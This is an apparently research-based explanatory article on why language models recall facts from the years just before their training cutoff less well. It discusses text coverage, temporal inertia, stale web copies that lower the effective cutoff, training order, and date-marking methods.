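The most obvious problem for the coverage explanation is that models score high on early societies. In the test by Hauser and colleagues, models did better on societies of 8000–6000 BCE than on those of 1500–2000 CE, about which there is vastly more text. On the French quiz, models also scored an average of 12 points lower on questions about the 2010s than on "historical" ones. If coverage explained this gap, each historical fact in the quiz would have about 16 times as many supporting documents as each fact about the 2010s, based on the rough curve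 from BLOOM-176B.

Quiz questions about older periods may each have more text behind them, even though those periods have less text overall, because every textbook repeats the same battles and kings. Luo and colleagues found some support for this when they measured the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to short descriptions of the events in Wikipedia's timelines. It was roughly the same for all periods since 1700, and slightly higher for recent ones. The period seems to matter little when the events are all famous.

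This reply works less well for the early societies. Few textbooks discuss whether a particular village of 7500 BCE had specialised buildings, so such facts probably don't have more supporting passages than facts about early modern kingdoms. A better explanation is that the answers about early societies are easy to guess. The coverage explanation is about recall, so it doesn't predict how well a model answers questions that require none.

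Another possible explanation is that writers have repeated settled facts in the same form for decades. The evidence that this consistency helps models learn facts is mixed. Gottesman and colleagues found that explicit names are associated with better recall of very frequent facts. But Chang and colleagues found that repeating a passage word for word had no lasting advantage over rewording it, and Nishida and colleagues found that passages using other names for a subject also seem to help.

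Agreement among the passages may matter more than their number. Nearly every text that names the victor of Waterloo names the same side, whereas texts about a football club name a dozen different managers. Two facts could then have 1,000 supporting passages each and still differ in how often a model recalls them, because other passages give different answers for one of them. Accuracy would still be linked to training text, but predicting it would require the share of passages that support the right answer as well as their number.

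Results for recent years fit the counts only in part. Accuracy on ArchivalQA's newspaper questions rose slightly up to 2005–2007, as expected if mentions peak around 2008 to 2010 in other collections as they do in OLMo 2's. But well after that peak, accuracy kept rising on TempLAMA, until 2015 and 2017, and was level on TiEBe from 2015 to 2022. If mentions of a year were a good measure of coverage, accuracy should have fallen over much of this time. The count of "In [year]" is probably a poor measure of how many passages cover each fact, though something other than coverage may have kept accuracy up.

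## Why do models often know the last years before the cutoff less well?

The most likely reason is that training data contains much less text about the newest facts than about the facts they replaced. When developers collect the data, people haven't yet written much about recent events, older pages still give the previous answer, and new web crawls pick up many old pages. Developers then train on this text in random order, which gives the newest documents no advantage. These causes can all operate at once, and few experiments separate them, but their effects should partly differ.

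### Too little text so far

People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the last year before the cutoff has had the least time to accumulate text. In the previous section's example, in which mentions of a year halve every ten years, a collection ending in 2023 had 7.5 times as many mentions of 2014 as of 2023. On the rough curve from BLOOM-176B, where ten times as many documents add ten percentage points, accuracy for 2023 would be lower by

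10 × log₁₀(7.5) ≈ 9 points

if the text about each year covers equally many facts. The gap to 2014 would be only about 6 points for 2022 and 3 points for 2020. A shortage of this kind should therefore hurt the final year most and fade quickly for the years before it.

Dhingra and colleagues found evidence that text supports facts about the years before it was written more than facts about the years after. They adapted nine copies of a model, each to news from a different year between 2010 and 2018, and tested each copy on the other years. Scores fell on both earlier and later years, but more steeply on later ones. News from 2014 still mentions much of what happened in 2012 but can't report events in 2016. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* reports the same asymmetry for general web text, where training on older text and testing on newer text hurt performance more than the reverse.

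A shortage of text should affect new facts whether or not they replaced older ones. Consistent with this, Herel and colleagues found that models dated news events less accurately the closer the events were to the cutoff, even though a news event has no earlier answer that a model could give instead. But scores on TiEBe were level up to 2022, which suggests that the shortage ends within a year or so for events prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia's yearly lists. If models did worse on recent facts than on older ones with the same number of supporting passages, a lack of text couldn't be the reason.

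### Old facts outnumber new ones

A model can give an outdated fact even when its training data contains plenty of text supporting the new one. Wallat and colleagues proposed this explanation, temporal inertia, for the decline in performance on TempLAMA after 2017.

Suppose a footballer spends 20 years at one club and then one year at another, and that 50 texts about him appear each year. The training data then contains 1,000 texts that name the old club and 50 that name the new one. A model that ignores dates and gives each answer as often as it appears in the texts will name the new club

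50 / (1,000 + 50) = 4.8% of the time,

whatever year the question names. A model that always gives the most probable answer will never name it.

Now suppose that the model does use dates, and that texts matching the year in the question count 20 times as much as the others. For a question about the player's last year, the share of the new club rises to

(20 × 50) / (1,000 + 20 × 50) = 50%.

When asked about any of the 20 earlier years, the same model names the correct club 97.5% of the time, because the 50 matching texts and the 950 others about the old club all name the same club. The model is equally sensitive to dates in both cases, but a correct answer depends heavily on this sensitivity only after the change. Waiting to train a new model helps only slowly. If the player has been at his new club for five years by then, a new model that ignores dates will still name that club only 20%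 of the time.

Inertia can also produce a falling curve without any loss of knowledge. Suppose every footballer in a test played for one club from 2010 to 2016 and another from 2017 to 2020. A model that always names the first club scores 100% for the first seven years and 0% for the last four. If ten players instead change clubs, one each year from 2011 to 2020, the same model's score declines smoothly from 100% for 2010 to 50% for 2015 and 0% for 2020. A model that always named the last club would produce a rising curve, so ignoring dates creates the slope and inertia makes it fall.

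Models tend to give the best-known answer, which isn't always the oldest. Dhingra and colleagues list ten questions that a model trained without dates got wrong. In five cases it gave an answer from an earlier time, such as placing the American football player Peyton Manning at the Indianapolis Colts in 2014, when he was with the Denver Broncos. In the other five it gave a later answer, such as naming Theresa May as British prime minister in 2011, five years before she took office. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the even split doesn't indicate how common each error is. But the examples suggest why the last years before the cutoff are different. For a question about the middle of the period that the data covers, a more famous answer can come from an earlier or a later time, but near the end it almost always comes from an earlier one, because the data contains hardly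 any text about whoever comes next.

The inertia rates of 9% to 19% measured in the 2024 study fit this account but can't confirm it, because a model that was never trained on the newer fact would also give the old answer. Llama 2's response to prompts that pointed to 2022 is better evidence, since the model evidently held newer facts that it didn't use by default.

If inertia is the cause, a model should also miss a new answer more often when it learned the old one more strongly. Of two head coaches appointed in the same month, it should more often miss the one whose predecessor served for 20 years than the one whose predecessor served for six months. If the predecessor's time in office made no difference among equally well-covered successors, inertia would be a poor explanation. Inertia can't explain a decline on single events, such as those in the test by Herel and colleagues.

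### The data is older than its label

Developers usually state a single cutoff, but much of the text may be years older. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, developed a way to estimate this from the model alone. They took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collected a version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well a model predicts the first 512 tokens of each version, using perplexity:

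perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token in turn. If every token gets a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and lower values mean better prediction. The researchers averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%. The month with the lowest average is the one whose version of Wikipedia the model matches best, and they call this date the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. It can be earlier than the newest version in the training data, because it depends on the overall mix of versions in the data.

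The method gave the expected date where the training data was simple. GPT-J and two other models were trained on the Pile, a dataset that contains three copies of a Wikipedia download from March 2020, and all three models predicted the versions from March 2020 best. The RedPajama models, however, predicted versions from mid-2019 best, although their data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

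To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training text for old versions of the pages, and they identified two causes. The first is that a web crawl collects whatever is online, including pages nobody has updated for years and copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. A crawl from 2023 therefore contains versions of articles going back to 2016. In the RedPajama data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

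The second cause is that programs for removing duplicates miss many of these copies. Two versions of an article may differ only in their citation numbers or spacing, and a program that looks for identical passages keeps both. One Falcon dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site, yet copies from elsewhere were common enough that the model trained on it matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020. Removing duplicates can also move the effective cutoff earlier. This happened when the developers of the Pile removed the extra copies of the 2020 download, which gave more weight to the old versions from web crawls.

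This is relevant to the decline in the 2024 study. Alpaca-7B was built on Meta's first LLaMA model, whose web crawls dated from 2017 to 2020, and LLaMA also best matched versions of Wikipedia from those years. The copy of Wikipedia in LLaMA's training data was newer and probably covered Tom Brady's move to Tampa Bay, but most of the web text dated from when he still played for the Patriots. For Alpaca-7B and RedPajama-7B, 2018 to 2020 may in effect have been the last years of the data, rather than years well before its end. This can't be checked for text-davinci-003, because OpenAI hasn't published its training data.

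Newer models show even larger gaps. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to five models with a cutoff of December 2023 and compared the results with those of their verb-tense test. The table shows some of these models and three older ones.

| Model | Training data ends | Wikipedia version predicted best | First year treated as present by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
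| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 2022 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Llama 3.1 8B thus looks like a model from May 2019, 55 months before its cutoff. A small part of this gap may come from the method. The original page versions end in April 2023, and if the newer test used the same range, it couldn't have returned any date from the last eight months before the cutoff. Meta hasn't released the model's training data, so nobody outside the company can count the page versions in it as Cheng and colleagues did for RedPajama.

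Across 13 models, the Wikipedia method missed the stated cutoff by 2.71 years on average, and the verb-tense test by only 0.85 years. The two tests measure different things, so the smaller error doesn't make the verb-tense test a better guide to a model's facts. Texts written before 2022 rarely contain the words "In 2022 there", so even a modest amount of newer text can determine which verb the model predicts next. But a few new versions of a Wikipedia page have little effect if the training data contains many old ones. Both results can therefore be right for Llama 3.1 8B, because it was trained on some text from 2022 and 2023, but older versions of the same pages outnumber the newer ones.

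The Wikipedia result is probably the more relevant warning for questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a team, because old and new answers compete in much the same way as page versions do. But the model can still know things from after the date in that result, and many edits to a page change only its wording.

News articles don't have this problem, since newspapers rarely republish a report in dozens of versions. Cheng and colleagues also tested models trained on the Pile with *New York Times* articles, using 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. The models' predictions became worse in early 2020, when the web crawls in their data ended. The effective cutoff for news therefore matched the stated one. If old copies are an important cause of the decline, the decline should be stronger for facts that people look up on regularly revised pages than for events in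 dated news reports. The flat scores on TiEBe fit this prediction.

Comparing models would be a stricter test. GPT-J's training data is weighted towards Wikipedia as of March 2020, while RedPajama's is weighted towards mid-2019 despite its later cutoff. If both models' performance on the same dated questions fell equally towards early 2020, old copies of Wikipedia pages would be an unlikely cause.

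Some models have no documented training cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists the cutoffs of several Qwen2.5 models and a Mistral model as undocumented. The documentation of the instruction-trained OLMo 2 model gives no cutoff either, so the researchers had to search OLMo 2's first-stage training data to find out when texts from the committee that sets US interest rates stop appearing.

### Training in random order

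Developers normally shuffle their training text, so a document from 2013 is as likely to appear near the end of training as one from 2023. Chang and colleagues showed that models gradually forget facts as they train on other text, but in shuffled data this affects old and new documents alike. Shuffling therefore removes an advantage that recent text would have if the model trained on it last, though it doesn't by itself cause the weakness in recent years.

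Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. They trained models with 6 billion parameters on Common Crawl collections in date order and compared them with models trained on shuffled data, the usual method. They tested both on more than 7,000 questions tied to particular times. The models trained in date order had fresher and more precisely dated knowledge, and did about as well as the others on general language tasks. The shuffled models did best on older data, which Pilchen and colleagues attribute to older facts probably being repeated.

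If changing only the order of training makes a model's knowledge fresher, at least some of the newer facts must have appeared in the data often enough to learn, so a lack of text can't fully explain the gap. This result also supports the inertia explanation, since repetition seems to give older facts an advantage that training order can partly offset. If date order had made no difference to recent facts, we could rule out shuffling as a contributor.

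Training in date order can also make models forget earlier years. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) invented biographies of 25,000 people, with 1,000 records for each person between 2000 and 2024. Birthdays stayed the same, while employers changed fairly often. They trained small models, with 110 to 682 million parameters, on the same records either in date order or shuffled. The models trained in date order knew the period they had just trained on but quickly forgot earlier ones. Models trained on shuffled records did well on all years.

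Zhao and Zhu explain the difference by how much a model gains from using the year. They compare the lowest loss (prediction error) that a model could reach with and without it:

benefit of the year = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year

Suppose a person worked for Google and later for PepsiCo, and a stretch of shuffled training text contains equally many records of each job. Without the year, a model can do no better than give each employer a probability of 50%, for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. With the year, it can be right every time, for a loss of 0, so training pushes the model to use the date. If the text is in date order instead, a stretch from the person's time at Google contains only Google records. The loss can then reach 0 with or without the year, so training does little to teach the model what the year means. Date order may therefore make a model more current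 but worse at telling years apart.

This conflicts with the finding by Pilchen and colleagues that training in date order made knowledge more precisely dated. A plausible reason is that each new web crawl contains many old pages and repeats older facts, which should reduce forgetting and mix conflicting answers together. The invented records lacked this repetition because each period's facts appeared only in their own place in the sequence.

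Zhao and Zhu also tried a compromise, shuffling the older records and leaving only the most recent years in date order. This was the only arrangement that gave high accuracy on both questions about past years and undated questions about the present. They then briefly trained Gemma-2-9B, an existing instruction-trained model, on records arranged this way. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Some of this gain must come from the extra training on those facts and not from their order. Order had a clearer effect on later changes, where the model needed 1.8 times fewer steps to learn a corrected fact than it did after training on the same records in shuffled order.

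### Traces of training order and late stages

Date order might also help because a model's internal activity can reflect how recently it was trained on something. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) found this by training Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about real people, but made-up names such as "sjdhf" replaced the real ones so the model couldn't draw on earlier knowledge. A simple classifier that used only the model's internal activity could distinguish names from the first and last sets with over 90% accuracy, including names it hadn't been trained to classify. With some extra training, the model itself could state which set a name came from about 80% of the time.

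The trace remained after 30 more passes through all six sets in mixed order. The classifier was still right about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers mixed the sets from the start, it did no better than guessing. So a model trained on shuffled data, as is usual, gets no such clue about which of two facts is newer. A model trained in date order would get one, but it is unclear whether the model would use it to choose between conflicting answers, because the six sets were about different people and never contradicted each other.

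Most developers, however, train in stages rather than shuffling all the text together. They often finish with a smaller, more carefully selected collection, followed by instruction training, and these late stages can favour recent text. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the present year implied by OLMo 2's verb tenses jumped between the two main stages, from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Counts of years and verb tenses in the training text moved in the same direction, while the implied year stayed fairly stable within each stage.

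The late stage helped much less with facts. The finished base models still gave the current answer to only 4% of prompts about recurring events, and they still matched Wikipedia from autumn 2018 best. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found a similar limit in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Models performed worse when their main training text and the test came from different times, and fine-tuning on specific tasks didn't make up for it.

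If late training stages do strongly affect which facts a model knows, changing only the dates of the text in the last stage should shift the period the model knows best. OLMo 2 would suit this experiment because its data and intermediate versions are public.

### Marking text with its date

Dates are useful to a model trained on shuffled text, but most text doesn't include them. In the news collection that Dhingra and colleagues used, only about 3.9% of sentences mention a year between 2010 and 2018. The rest contain conflicting claims without showing when each applies. This leads to the averaging problem, in which a model has little confidence in any of the answers.

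Their remedy, proposed in 2021, was to put the publication year in front of each piece of training text, as in "year: 2014". They used a million news articles for each year, so that no year was short of text. They compared one model trained without dates, one trained with them, and a set of nine models that each specialised in a single year. The table shows their F1 scores on TempLAMA.

| Approach | Parameters | 2010–2018 | 2019–2020 (after the training data) |
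|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one per year | 6.6 billion in total | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year in front of the text | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Marking the year raised scores by only 1.5 points for the years in the data. None of the models predicted any of the changes after 2018, so for 2019 and 2020 the model with year markers was better only at carrying unchanged facts forward. Larger models gained more from the markers. Over all years, the gain was 2.1 points for a model with 11 billion parameters and zero for one with 110 million.

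The more practical benefit was that the dated model was easier to update. When the researchers trained the undated model further on a mixture of old news and news from 2019, it learned about 2019 but got worse on earlier years. The dated model got only slightly worse on those years, as long as no more than 60% of the mixture was from 2019. With an equal mixture, 10,000 additional steps brought it to the level of a model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps.

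Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that a publication date is an imperfect guide because it can differ from the time the text is about. Adding dates also doesn't fix a shortage of text. Web pages are harder to date than news articles, especially when a 2023 crawl collects a copy of a 2016 encyclopedia entry. Labeling that page with the crawl date would teach the model that the old answer was right in 2023.

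Researchers have since tried several ways of building time into a model:

- *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024) introduced BiTimeBERT 2.0, which learned from news through three training tasks designed to make it take account of time. It did better than existing models on a range of tasks involving time, including some outside the period of its training text.
- *TiMoE* (2025) combines separate sub-models for different periods and switches off those from after the date of the question. It scored about 3% higher than well-known models of similar size and gave fewer outdated answers. Those models had different training data, which may account for some of the difference.
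- *Engram Injection* (2026) describes training on pairs of old and new answers to the same question, together with a signal for the current time. The training penalises the model unless the old answer is clearly more probable before the change and the new one clearly more probable after it.

The TimeStress comparisons showed that a date can shift the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough to change the answer. *Engram Injection* presents a method that addresses this weakness. The method requires someone to supply the old answer, the new one and the time of the change, whereas putting a year in front of a document requires only the document's date.
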